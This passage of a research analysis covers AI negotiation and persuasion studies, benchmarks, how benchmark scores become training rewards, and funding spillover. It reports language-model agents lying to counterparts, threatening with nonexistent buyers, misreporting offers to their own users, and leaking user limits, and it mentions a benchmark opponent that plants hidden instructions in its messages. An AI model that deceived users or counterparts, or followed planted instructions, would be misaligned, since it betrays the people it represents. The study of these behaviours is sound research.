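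The design of the game probably matters too. In all three projects, the agents' opponents or audiences could not punish a lie later. In DeepMind's Diplomacy research, by contrast, an agent that was free to break agreements learned to do so very rarely when most other players retaliated. Training agents to get good deals may therefore make them more honest or less, depending on whether lies have consequences during training.

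### Knowing what the other side wants

To deceive skillfully in bargaining, an agent must use what it knows about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that language models are surprisingly bad at using such knowledge, even when they have a lot of it.

The researchers had copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, the delivery date, the warranty and the interior. In some negotiations, they gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's priorities. The table shows each side's average score over 100 negotiations per condition, where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the best possible contract for that side.

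| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer benefited. The seller's result fell slightly, but the drop was small enough that it could be chance. Sellers tended to just give buyers what they wanted, rather than using the list to charge for the terms the buyer cared about most. When the two sides preferred different options for features such as the interior or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or the interior got almost no increase in price in return.

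The models understood the information, and in their written reasoning they identified the other side's main priorities early and mostly correctly. But the final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Telling the models to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return didn't help either. Among informed agents, it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% without making the deals more efficient.

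This is evidence that some models can read another party's wishes without being able to exploit them. It is limited to models from 2025, though, since the researchers replicated the experiments only with DeepSeek-R1. Other models from that year did better in the simpler bilateral-trade tests, where price was the only issue. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost and then came down. It took 88% of the surplus from a weak buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 68% from a copy of itself. It got more from the weaker buyer without any bargaining training from the researchers, but perhaps only because there was just one number to bargain over.

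The results of Cosentino and colleagues suggest that general models can't yet use information about others strategically. If so, the models are less dangerous negotiators than their reasoning implies, but bargaining research also has more room to improve them. The paper proposes searching explicitly over sequences of offers and training on whole negotiations. If that worked, sellers would find better trades, such as swapping a warranty for a higher price, but they would also know where to press a buyer. A funder would have more reason to expect a project with this aim to add strategic ability that models wouldn't otherwise gain than one that teaches a model to ask for a lower price.

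### AI against debate champions and canvassers

General models are already much better at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

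| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This may have helped them a little, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

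The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

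These studies also differ from negotiations because participants had no reason to resist a good argument, whereas a buyer who agrees too easily loses money. The researchers say that experienced negotiators or salespeople might do better against AI than the people they tested.

### Where the persuasive advantage comes from

The researchers prompted commercial models from several companies rather than training them to persuade. They told the models to rely on providing information, the strategy that had worked best in their earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). That study assigned prompts at random and compared how many claims each prompt produced with how far people's attitudes moved. It also estimated how further training affects persuasion and accuracy, which matters here because a developer could reward persuasion directly, without any bargaining.

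In the newer experiments, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the average number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. This is only a correlation, and limiting the AI also changed other things, such as how much people enjoyed the conversation. But both results suggest that the AI's advantage over experts comes mostly from how much information it can deliver.

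The AI's ability to write many relevant claims very quickly comes from general training, and nothing in these experiments connects it with bargaining research. We can't rule out that bargaining research contributed, because AI companies don't publish everything they train on. Even at human speed, the AI did as well as coached debaters, and the experiments don't show where that skill came from. But the part of the AI's advantage that researchers can explain doesn't look like a negotiation skill, so another haggling project would probably add little to it unless the project rewarded a model for changing people's minds.

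Such a reward would be risky, because people seem bad at telling true claims from false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt lied to. If that holds in training, an audience's choices neither reward lies as such nor discourage them. That may be why El and Zou found more false claims in most of their tests and fewer in one. A project that trains models on people's reactions would need to check the claims separately and penalise the false ones.

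## What negotiation benchmarks measure and how they become training targets

Training an agent to negotiate requires a way to score its negotiations, which a benchmark already provides. A benchmark has scenarios, opponents and a scorer that turns each outcome into a number. If developers use that number as the reward, the benchmark becomes a training environment, and the agent learns whatever raises the score.

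### From a score to a reward

Ranking models on a benchmark doesn't change any of them, although it may show developers where theirs is weak. The benchmark contributes to capabilities when someone changes an agent's prompt, its scaffold (software that organises a model's work before each reply) or the model itself, and keeps the change because the score went up. Reinforcement learning automates this step and repeats it many times without anyone reading the negotiations.

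Automation needs a score that a program can compute. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* that maths and code have built-in checks that make reinforcement learning possible, but negotiation does not. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, supplies one with a simulated opponent whose hidden limits and rules the evaluator knows. They built it for diagnosis, but a program that can grade 1,800 negotiations per agent could also grade negotiations during training.

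Researchers have already taken this step with several negotiation benchmarks, sometimes in the paper that introduced the benchmark. For example, Oh and colleagues raised their model's MERIT score just by using the score in its prompt. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) describes PrincipalBench, a test of loyalty to the user, and efforts by its creators to improve models. Prompting and distillation (training on another model's output) made models either leak fewer secrets but refuse more, or refuse less but leak more.

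Other researchers can turn a benchmark into a training target without its creators' involvement. SPIRAL took its training games from TextArena, a collection of text games for testing models. Training games can also become tests. Lewis and colleagues trained agents on Deal or No Deal in 2017, and *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) now uses it as a test. These are all research projects, so they show that turning a benchmark into a training target is easy, but not how often AI companies do it.

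### Surplus created and surplus claimed

NegotiationArena, an early benchmark for language models from 2024, tested four models. In one game, a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of a single good, and in another, two players split $100. The surplus from a deal is fixed in both games, so they mostly measure how well a model claims value. The 2026 benchmarks cover more, but their main scores measure different things.

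| Benchmark | Models | Surplus created | Surplus claimed | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PieArena (February) | 13 | Reported separately | Decides the ranking | Reported separately |
| TERMS-Bench (May) | 13 | Only through the deal rate | Main score | Rule violations only |
| SovereignNegotiation-Bench (July) | 17 | Only through reaching a deal | Reported separately | Main score |
| PRESENT (autumn) | 8 | Only as part of the payout | Payout | Reported separately |

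In PieArena's business-school scenarios, Zhu and colleagues gave the parties up to six rounds to agree. They measured surplus created in the job-offer negotiations between two copies of a model. For the ranking, they had different models negotiate with each other over a job, a licence and the price of a repair or similar job, and estimated each model's skill θ from its share of the surplus:

expected share = logistic(θ₁ − θ₂ + γx + φ)

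Here x is 1 if the first party speaks first and −1 if it doesn't, γ is the effect of speaking first, and φ is the advantage of the first party's role. The logistic function turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. In price haggling, GPT-5 had a skill of 0.46 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had −0.44. Without the effects of speaking order and role, GPT-5's expected share of the surplus against Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be about 71%. The ranking uses only shares, so making the surplus larger doesn't raise a model's rank.

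GPT-5 also did well against trained students. It took 60% of the surplus in a negotiation over only the price of a property. In a job negotiation with several terms, the students took 54%, which is too close to half to show that either side was better.

### The gain from PieArena's scaffold

Zhu and colleagues also tested a scaffold that has the model privately summarise the offers so far, infer what the other side wants, and then plan its next message. Its instructions for planning are to trade terms it values less for terms it values more, but also to open ambitiously and seek "the highest feasible value". The scaffold is therefore meant to help the model both create and claim value.

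According to the paper, the scaffold significantly increased the surplus created by six of the 13 models. Grok 3's average rose from 85% to 96% of the maximum and Claude Opus 4.5's from 80% to 90%, while GPT-5's, already at 96%, barely changed. However, these averages include only negotiations that ended in a verified agreement, and the scaffold reduced the number of those from 240 to 222 out of 260 attempts.

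| | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Average surplus per agreement | 86% | 92% |
| Average surplus per attempt, counting failures as zero | 79% | 78% |

By the second measure, the scaffold produced no overall gain. Opus 4.5 still clearly improved, but Grok 3 got worse because it reached only 15 agreements in 20 attempts instead of 19. An agreement counts as verified only if both sides submit the same terms and follow the scenario's rules, so some of the failures may be mistakes in the final submission rather than breakdowns in the talks. Even so, a developer who chose this scaffold for its score per agreement could end up with an agent that closes fewer deals.

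### Diagnosing why an agent gets a poor deal

TERMS-Bench covers only price negotiations. Its main score multiplies the share of worthwhile deals that the agent closes by the average share of the surplus it keeps in them. For the earlier seller, who has a cost of 40 and a buyer who would pay 100, closing 90% of deals at a price of 85 scores 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, while closing 90% at 70 scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Both create the same surplus, so the scores differ only because the seller claims more of it at the higher price.

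The simulated opponent has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance, from conciliatory to aggressive. In some scenarios no worthwhile deal exists, and the agent should walk away. Zhang and colleagues also designed six kinds of opponent, which differ in how much they react to the agent's offers and how much their messages reveal their stance.

To find out why an agent falls short, the researchers repeat the same negotiation with more information. They first give the agent the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits, and then the traits themselves. This splits the gap to the best possible strategy against the simulator into three parts:

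total gap = inference gap + uncertainty gap + control gap

An agent that improves a lot when it is given the probabilities was bad at reading its opponent. If it still does poorly when it knows everything, it is bad at acting on what it knows. These results are more informative than a ranking, and also more useful to a developer who wants a tougher negotiator, because they show what to train.

None of the six headline measures checks whether an agent's messages are true. But training on TERMS-Bench would give agents little reason to learn to lie because, as Liu notes, an agent's words can't change the simulator's economic decisions. An agent trained there might get better at making offers without getting better at persuasion. The drawback is that the benchmark can't show whether an agent would deceive an opponent whose decisions its messages could change.

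### One set of negotiations, two rankings

PieArena's published figures show how much a ranking depends on the scoring rule. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each negotiator's messages with its private instructions and count the false claims of fact, such as an invented instruction from a boss. The table shows seven of the 13 models. Both rankings use the same negotiations, which were over a job or a licence and run without the scaffold.

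| Model | Average share of surplus | Rank by share | Lies per 100 messages | Rank by honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.9% | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.1% | 2 | 48 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 51.7% | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.8% | 8 | 33 | 12 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 44.8% | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 36.5% | 13 | 6 | 2 |

Ranking models by honesty alone would also be a poor rule, because o4-mini is honest but gets bad deals. A combined rule could subtract 0.2 percentage points from a model's share for each lie it tells per 100 messages. Opus 4.5 would then stay first with a score of 54.2, Grok 4 would rise from sixth to fourth, and Gemini 3 Pro would fall from second to seventh.

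The choice matters for training because lying was correlated with better deals. Across 3,270 agreements, a negotiator that told one more lie per message than its opponent got 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus on average. If lying causes the gain, a reward based on share of the surplus would encourage it. The penalty in the example is about six times the average gain, but it might still be too small in training, because an agent would learn to tell the lies that increase its share the most.

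Negotiators that a judge model rated as better long-term business partners got a smaller share of the surplus, an effect about as large as that of lying. Ranking negotiators by share therefore tends to favour those that others might not want to deal with again.

A model's honesty also depends on the scenario. In negotiations over price alone, o4-mini told 47 lies per 100 messages, more than any other model except Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was one of the most honest models in job and licence negotiations, so a developer who tested it only on those would have overestimated its honesty.

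A small auction experiment shows that models can reach the same outcomes while bidding differently. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two models in an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true value. Each model produced the efficient allocation in all 30 of its trials. One bid its exact value every time, while the other did so in 3.3% of trials, although its bids were usually close to its value.

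### Scoring loyalty to the user

SovereignNegotiation-Bench scores models mainly on their conduct. Liu based it on the duties that a human agent owes a client under American agency law. A model negotiates matters such as refunds, medical bills and deposits for a simulated user, against an opponent that follows a script. Each of 252 situations appears in seven versions with different opponent tactics, giving 1,764 scenarios. The opponent cooperates in one version, invents a deadline in another, and hides an instruction to the model in its message in a third.

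The user sets limits on what the agent may accept, and some deals and documents require the user's approval. In 30% of situations, the user tightens the limits partway through. The main score, "faithful success", requires the agent to reach a deal within the user's limits if one exists and to make no deal otherwise. The agent must also not breach loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which scored between 6% and 75%. Liu ran them with little or no reasoning before each reply, so some might do better in normal use. A reference agent that follows fixed rules scored 92%, but Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios work.

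The benchmark also measures how much an agent loses by revealing private information. If the agent reveals the worst offer its user would accept, the opponent offers exactly that and stops conceding. Adding one sentence that reveals this limit cut the reference agent's average surplus from 0.70 to zero. Today's language models are usually less ruthless opponents, so the loss may be smaller in practice. The tested models revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

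Ranking the models by deal rate gives much the same order as ranking them by faithful success, so deal rate could serve as a rough ranking of these models. It would be a much worse training reward, because 48% of the agreements they reached breached at least one duty, and rewarding every agreement would have rewarded those breaches too.

Training on faithful success should protect users better, but it wouldn't necessarily make agents honest with their opponents, because false claims to opponents don't affect the main score. An agent could keep its user's secrets, stay within its authority and still bluff. Keeping secrets also helps an agent claim more of the surplus, so even this score rewards some skill at claiming it.

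### How agents behave when the user is present

Most benchmarks give the agent written instructions and leave it to negotiate alone. In PRESENT, Pan and colleagues compared this with negotiations in which one side's user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, stays available to answer questions and must approve the deal. The comparison covers 11,200 runs with eight models and seven games, including two from NegotiationArena.

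The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 36% in haggling over one good and 26% in splitting $100, but there was no clear gain in the two games where players divide several kinds of items they value differently. Having a user available therefore seems to help agents claim value but not create it.

Agents with a user also behaved worse. Misconduct towards the other side, such as threatening to sell to buyers who don't exist, roughly doubled. In 14.3% of games, agents misinformed their own user or put unjustified pressure on them. One agent told its user that a $48 offer was $52.

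When the user sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain in earnings disappeared but the misconduct remained. Passing information between a user and an opponent gives an agent more chances to make mistakes, so some of this misconduct may come from confusion rather than deception.

Misconduct was also uncorrelated with earnings, unlike the lies in PieArena. The two studies count different things, since Pan and colleagues include misstatements about earlier offers that may help nobody. If the lack of correlation also held in training, a reward based on earnings would neither encourage nor remove this misconduct, so developers would have to measure and penalise it separately.

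### Designing benchmarks to limit spillover

A benchmark designer can try to limit spillover by scoring something other than the agent's own share. Joint gains are easy to score reproducibly, because the designer knows what each outcome is worth to both sides. But in a negotiation over price alone, joint gains are the same at every acceptable price. If an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer, a seller rewarded only for joint gains has no reason to prefer a price of 70 to one of 41. The product of the two sides' gains, which Nash's solution maximises, does differ between these prices. It is 59 (1 × 59) at 41 and 900 (30 × 30) at 70.

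Honesty scores are harder to reproduce because they often require a judge. When Zhu and colleagues compared eight language models with human annotators, the correlation between each model's lie counts and the annotators' ranged from 0.21 to 0.76. Replacing the judge can therefore change the results, and later researchers may have to replace it if a company withdraws the original model. Liu measures confidentiality without a judge by searching messages for specific facts and phrases. Anyone can repeat those checks, but an agent in training could learn to reveal the same information in words that the search misses.

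Scoring agents on honesty and joint gains mainly affects whether they learn to exploit others. It won't necessarily reduce improvements in general reasoning, as the MARSHAL experiments with a cooperative card game suggest.

Designers could also withhold the training scenarios, publishing only a few examples and running other people's agents on a private server. But then outsiders couldn't check the scenarios or find errors in the scorer. Zhu and colleagues object that hidden test sets reduce transparency and may still leak into training data.

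Withholding scenarios also protects little if they are easy to recreate. GAMESMITH, for example, turned three simple games into 26 new ones. Withholding would make more difference for scenarios that took experts a long time to write, or for large collections of scored negotiations.

Current practice is closer to full release. Zhu and colleagues collected over 25,000 negotiations between models and published the dataset under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. They hope it will be used for "capability improvement", among other things. Pan and colleagues have released their code and data, and Liu plans to release code, scenarios and logs.

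A third option is to publish results without the improved agent. Nobody outside the project could reproduce the improvement, but detailed results would still allow some checks. For instance, readers can see from the published counts alone that agents reached fewer agreements with PieArena's scaffold. Withholding that scaffold would have achieved little, because it consists of two prompts that a developer could easily recreate. Withholding a trained model would protect more, because rebuilding it would take training data and computing power. The researchers could still give independent reviewers access to the model.

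The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* address some of these problems. They require well-justified metrics and call for applicants to describe the other players in detail, including whether an agent plays copies of itself. They also call for careful attention to whether others can exploit the agent, which would count against a benchmark that rewards agents for agreeing to everything.

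None of the guidelines covers reuse for training or what to withhold. One of them could even make a benchmark more attractive as a training target. Applicants must explain why progress in AI won't quickly push scores to the maximum, and the Foundation suggests benchmarks whose difficulty can increase as agents improve. Such a benchmark stays informative for longer, but for the same reason it can also remain useful for training agents.

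The guidelines also allow projects to develop uncooperative agents to test safeguards, as long as realistic training could produce such agents. The case for withholding agents is strongest here, because outside researchers may learn enough from the test results, and other people could use the agents to cause harm.

The Cooperative AI Foundation asks in its general grant criteria whether a project might contribute to more dangerous systems and whether the applicants manage that risk. But the funding call that Hammond announced in June 2026 offers grants of up to $1 million for "realistic, reproducible environments" for testing agents. Applicants who want to withhold scenarios would need another way to make their results reproducible, such as a private server that outside researchers can use.

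## How methods, game environments and researchers reach general AI development

Comparing a model's scores before and after training shows how a project changed that model, but not what happens when other researchers reuse the project's games and code, or when the project's members take their ideas to an AI company. These effects could be larger, but they are harder to measure, and most of the evidence about them comes from publication dates, interviews and acknowledgements.

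### From TextArena to GAMESMITH

TextArena, the open-source collection that supplied SPIRAL's games, appeared in April 2025. Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025, *TextArena*) designed it both to train models and to test social skills that most benchmarks leave out, including negotiation, persuasion and deception. They modelled its interface on OpenAI Gym, a standard toolkit for reinforcement learning, so that researchers could connect a model to any of the games with a few lines of code. They expected training on games to become "the next training paradigm" and planned to release records of games between people and leading commercial models.

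Other projects then built on the games:

| Date | Project | What it reused | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TextArena | The design of OpenAI Gym's interface | More than 57 text games |
| June 2025 | SPIRAL | Three TextArena games and the software to run them | A method for self-play training |
| 2026 | STRATAGEM | SPIRAL's three games | Rewards for the quality of reasoning |
| October 2026 | GAMESMITH | SPIRAL's three games, as templates | 26 new games and a new way to calculate baselines |

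The first step took only two months. Four of TextArena's six authors also worked on SPIRAL, and they were carrying out their own plan when they turned the test into a training method. The step to GAMESMITH took another 16 months and involved different people. One of them works at LIGHTSPEED, a games studio owned by the Chinese company Tencent, and the lead author did the research as an intern there.

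GAMESMITH also shows how an early design choice can persist. For each template, Li and colleagues wrote a fixed program that controls what each player can see and assigns the rewards. A language model then filled in the rest, such as which moves are legal and who has won. The fixed program makes every game zero-sum, so rewards in the four new negotiation games don't depend on the total surplus, as in Simple Negotiation.

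If Simple Negotiation had rewarded the total surplus instead, later projects might have copied that reward. But Li and colleagues wanted zero-sum games because self-play works well on them, so they might have picked a different game.

The chain is good evidence that a negotiation game can reach a company's researchers within 18 months. It doesn't show that a company has used the game to train a product, since all the published experiments used small open models. Negotiation was also a minor part of what passed along the chain. The training method and the software for running games would work just as well without it.

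### Noam Brown's path to reasoning models

Researchers can also carry ideas from bargaining research into general AI. The most prominent possible example is Noam Brown, who worked on Cicero at Meta and later worked at OpenAI on reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

Brown's interest in the idea began with poker. In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, Brown (2026) recalled that research groups used to compete by building ever larger poker programs. In 2015 his group's program lost an 80,000-hand match against four professionals. He then found that planning during play greatly improved performance, and a program that planned this way beat top professionals in 2017.

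Diplomacy seems to have strengthened his view. In the Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said that letting programs think before acting had made a huge difference in poker, Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi. He compared the gain to making a model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger.

He was already applying this to language models before he left Meta. In February 2023, in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), he discussed spending more computation at inference time, when a model produces its answer. He told Imbue that developers were making models bigger, but "the inference cost is still fixed". He joined OpenAI later that year.

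Hunter Lightman, a colleague at OpenAI, confirms that Brown pushed the idea. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, recorded after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, Lightman said that Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer, and that it improved whenever they did.

### What bargaining research can claim

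Brown had already learned the value of planning from two-player poker, which is zero-sum and leaves nothing to bargain over, so Diplomacy shouldn't get credit for all of this. The text of his Stanford slides covers poker and Go but doesn't mention Diplomacy. This is weak evidence, since a lecture has to leave things out, but it fits the order of events.

Reasoning models also had several other origins:

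- AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, took about 30 seconds over a move and played noticeably worse when it had to move instantly.
- By 2022, researchers had found that language models do better at many problems if a prompt gets them to write out their steps.
- Choosing the most common of many answers raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, on a set of maths problems from 33.6% to 50.3%.
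- Lightman had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to improve models at maths, and had helped build several specialised systems for it.

OpenAI was also working towards reasoning models before it hired Brown. Brown told Latent Space that he had a meal in late 2021 with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and that both thought language models needed some general way to reason. Brown expected this to take a long time, while Sutskever thought it might not be that hard. Brown later learned that Sutskever and others at OpenAI had already been working on it with reinforcement learning.

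The technique that worked was also very different from Cicero's planner. Brown told Sequoia Capital that earlier methods for thinking longer were specific to particular games. For example, AlphaGo's search method didn't work for poker. The team at OpenAI tried having a language model think for longer, and it began to detect its own mistakes and backtrack. Brown believes this would have achieved almost nothing with a model as weak as GPT-2, so the idea needed better language models.

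Bargaining research therefore deserves only a small part of the credit. Diplomacy was one of three games that convinced Brown, and his work on Cicero may have helped him get the job. But even a small contribution could have mattered if it made reasoning models arrive sooner. According to Brown, a colleague who left for a rival company before the release hadn't thought the work was that important. After the release, the rival changed its whole research agenda. So anything that sped up the first reasoning model may also have sped up competing ones.

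### Multi-agent work at OpenAI

Brown's later work at OpenAI is closer to bargaining. He told Latent Space that his team studies cooperation and competition between AI systems, as well as ways to let models think for much longer. He hopes that large numbers of AI agents can build up knowledge together, as human civilisations have.

OpenAI isn't necessarily using the methods of earlier bargaining research. Brown said his team's approach is very different from past multi-agent work, much of which he considers too dependent on hand-designed rules. He used to think an agent needed a separate model of each other player, which Cicero had, but he now expects general models to learn to understand others as they become more capable.

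However, he said that training agents to deal with one another remains difficult, because self-play outside two-player zero-sum games can produce strange and overly defensive behaviour. A company that wants agents to cooperate and compete needs to solve this problem, which bargaining researchers also study. Their work could contribute more to such agents than it did to o1, although there is no public evidence yet that it has.

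### Other researchers who moved

Brown and probably Alex Wei worked on both Cicero and later general AI. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* is an interview with Brown, Wei and Sheryl Hsu about the OpenAI model they worked on, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Cicero's author list includes an Alexander Wei.

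Another name on that list, Weiyan Shi, also appears among SPIRAL's authors, and Guertler and colleagues thank a Weiyan Shi for supporting the ideas behind TextArena. If this is one person, that person connects Cicero to the chain of game environments. The methods are less closely connected. Liu and colleagues contrast SPIRAL with Cicero because Cicero used a separate planning algorithm and was built to win Diplomacy.

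Cicero had 26 named authors, and those who went on to prominent projects are the easiest to notice. We therefore can't infer from these three cases how often people who work on bargaining move to general AI development, or how much of what they learned they use there.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has similar links. It lists Brown as an adviser, and it funded work on opponent shaping by Akbir Khan, who is now a researcher at Anthropic. Its trustees and other advisers include several people from Google DeepMind and one from Microsoft.

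A funder could see these connections as a risk because they give companies early access to new ideas, but they could also help safety research reach the people who train leading models. Knowing someone's job or advisory role isn't enough to tell which effect is larger, and Brown's role doesn't show that the Foundation influenced his work at OpenAI. Researchers would need to trace particular methods, which the dates and shared games make possible for GAMESMITH.

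### Who paid for the research

Liu and colleagues thank nine sources of support for SPIRAL, including the Cooperative AI Foundation and research programmes or gifts from Amazon, Sony, Microsoft, Character.AI and DoorDash. One of the nine was a contract with DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Two more companies, Thinking Machines Lab and Modal, gave them computing credits.

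Under two other agreements, DARPA also funded the study in which people played 24 games of Diplomacy against Cicero. Meta gave Wongkamjan and colleagues access to more than 40,000 human games for that study, and had already released Cicero's code. Military, corporate and charitable money supports much the same field, and sometimes the same paper.

Liu and colleagues don't say what the Cooperative AI Foundation paid for. The funding most likely came from a $450,000 grant for 2023–2025, "Cooperation and Negotiation in Large Language Models", to Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine. Jaques is SPIRAL's last author and one of the Foundation's advisers. Of the 12 grants on the Foundation's December 2024 list, only two are larger, at $500,000 each. The grant equals 3% of the Foundation's initial $15 million.

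Jaques and Levine planned a benchmark for conversations between language models and people. It would measure negotiation, deception, moral reasoning and the ability to model other agents. The Foundation hoped the benchmark would help people defend against deceptive or coercive models and lead to better methods for cooperation.

If this grant funded SPIRAL, money meant for measuring cooperation helped produce a method for improving general reasoning.

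That wouldn't be unusual in academic research. A grant often supports a group's work in general, and a group can find something more promising than its original plan. The $450,000 grant probably also paid for much besides SPIRAL. But a funder who looked only at the proposal would have missed this possible spillover.

### Commercial demand for negotiating agents

Whether the Foundation's money made a difference depends partly on how much companies would have invested anyway. The clearest commercial use is in purchasing, where Walmart's use of Pactum's agents shows that at least one very large company found automated negotiation worthwhile.

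Other signs from 2025 and 2026 are less direct. OpenAI has a team working on cooperation and competition between agents. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business supported TextArena, and a Tencent studio employed researchers who worked on GAMESMITH. Companies also gave money to the researchers behind SPIRAL.

These are signs of interest in agents and games, but not necessarily in negotiation. Guertler and colleagues say only that their sponsors helped "in various capacities", which could mean free use of models. Corporate gifts to a university group may support many unrelated projects. A games studio might want better computer-controlled characters or new games. To estimate demand properly, we would need to know how much companies spend on negotiation data, training and products.

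General training already makes models better at bargaining, so companies may not need to spend on negotiation specifically. A project that teaches a model to get a somewhat better price may therefore only bring forward an improvement that would come with the next general model.

### What would have happened without the grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation asks whether the work each grant would fund would probably happen anyway. It notes that its support is less essential if several groups are racing to solve the same problem.

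SPIRAL looks like such a case. SPAG had already trained a language model through self-play on a word game in 2024 and reported better reasoning. MARSHAL used a method similar to SPIRAL's in 2025, but without a negotiation game. Li and colleagues also describe several projects without any games, in which models write their own training problems and learn from checking the answers.

TextArena also had alternatives. Guertler and colleagues compare it with eight earlier collections, three of which have a similar interface for training. Levine, who shared the Foundation's grant with Jaques, had helped write one of them, LMRL-Gym, in 2023. TextArena was larger and easier to build on, but a group that wanted to train models on text games could have started without it.

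SPIRAL's computing was also inexpensive. One training run took about 200 chip-hours, which would cost about $600 at an assumed $3 per hour. The researchers' time and failed attempts must have cost far more, but they had eight other sources of support and might well have managed without the Foundation.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The expected speed-up from a project is

speed-up = (1 − q) × d

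where q is the chance that someone else would have done similar work at about the same time, and d is the delay if nobody had. Suppose q was 80% for SPIRAL and the delay would otherwise have been 12 months. SPIRAL then brought its method forward by 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months on average. If there was also only a 30% chance that SPIRAL depended on the Foundation's money, the grant's own effect was 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72 months, or about three weeks.

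These inputs are guesses. MARSHAL may also be partly based on SPIRAL, which came first. If so, MARSHAL is weaker evidence that the work would have happened anyway. If q were 30% and the chance that the grant was essential were 70%, the result would be almost six months. The lower estimate seems more plausible, given the earlier work and the number of other funders.

If other groups would soon have developed a method anyway, a funder who discounts its spillover into general AI development for that reason must also discount whatever it adds to safety.

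### Why early work can matter more than its cost

The strongest reason to doubt these low estimates is that a cheap piece of research can shape what many other people do. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave $134,175 to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for its contest at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference. The researchers adapted an existing set of simulated environments to test skills that included bargaining and commitment. The contest had a prize pool of only $10,000 but drew 672 submissions from 117 teams, according to the Foundation. Some of those teams would presumably have worked on something else without the contest.

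A standard environment can have a similar effect for years, because researchers prefer to reuse an environment that works and lets them compare results. Its early design then influences what later projects train and measure. This influence persists despite corporate spending, since companies also build on public code and ideas.

However, research can influence which environments people use without speeding up AI progress. If 117 teams switch benchmarks, the field may learn different things but no faster. TextArena may have determined which games SPIRAL used, but another group might have found comparable gains with different games a few months later.

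A grant is more likely to change the pace of progress when it supports an idea that few others are pursuing and many could use. Several groups and at least one company's researchers are already working on small variations on self-play, so a grant for more of that work is less likely to make a difference. A better candidate may be teaching agents to use what they know about the other side, which Cosentino and colleagues found they do poorly. A method that worked could spread as easily as SPIRAL's games did.

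## What bargaining research contributes to safety

A project that speeds up AI by a few weeks could still be worth funding if it helped prevent a war. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on the worst outcomes advanced AI could cause, has made the most detailed case that bargaining research might do this. Its researchers argue that AI systems could serve their owners faithfully and bargain skilfully, yet still fail to reach agreements they would all prefer to conflict.

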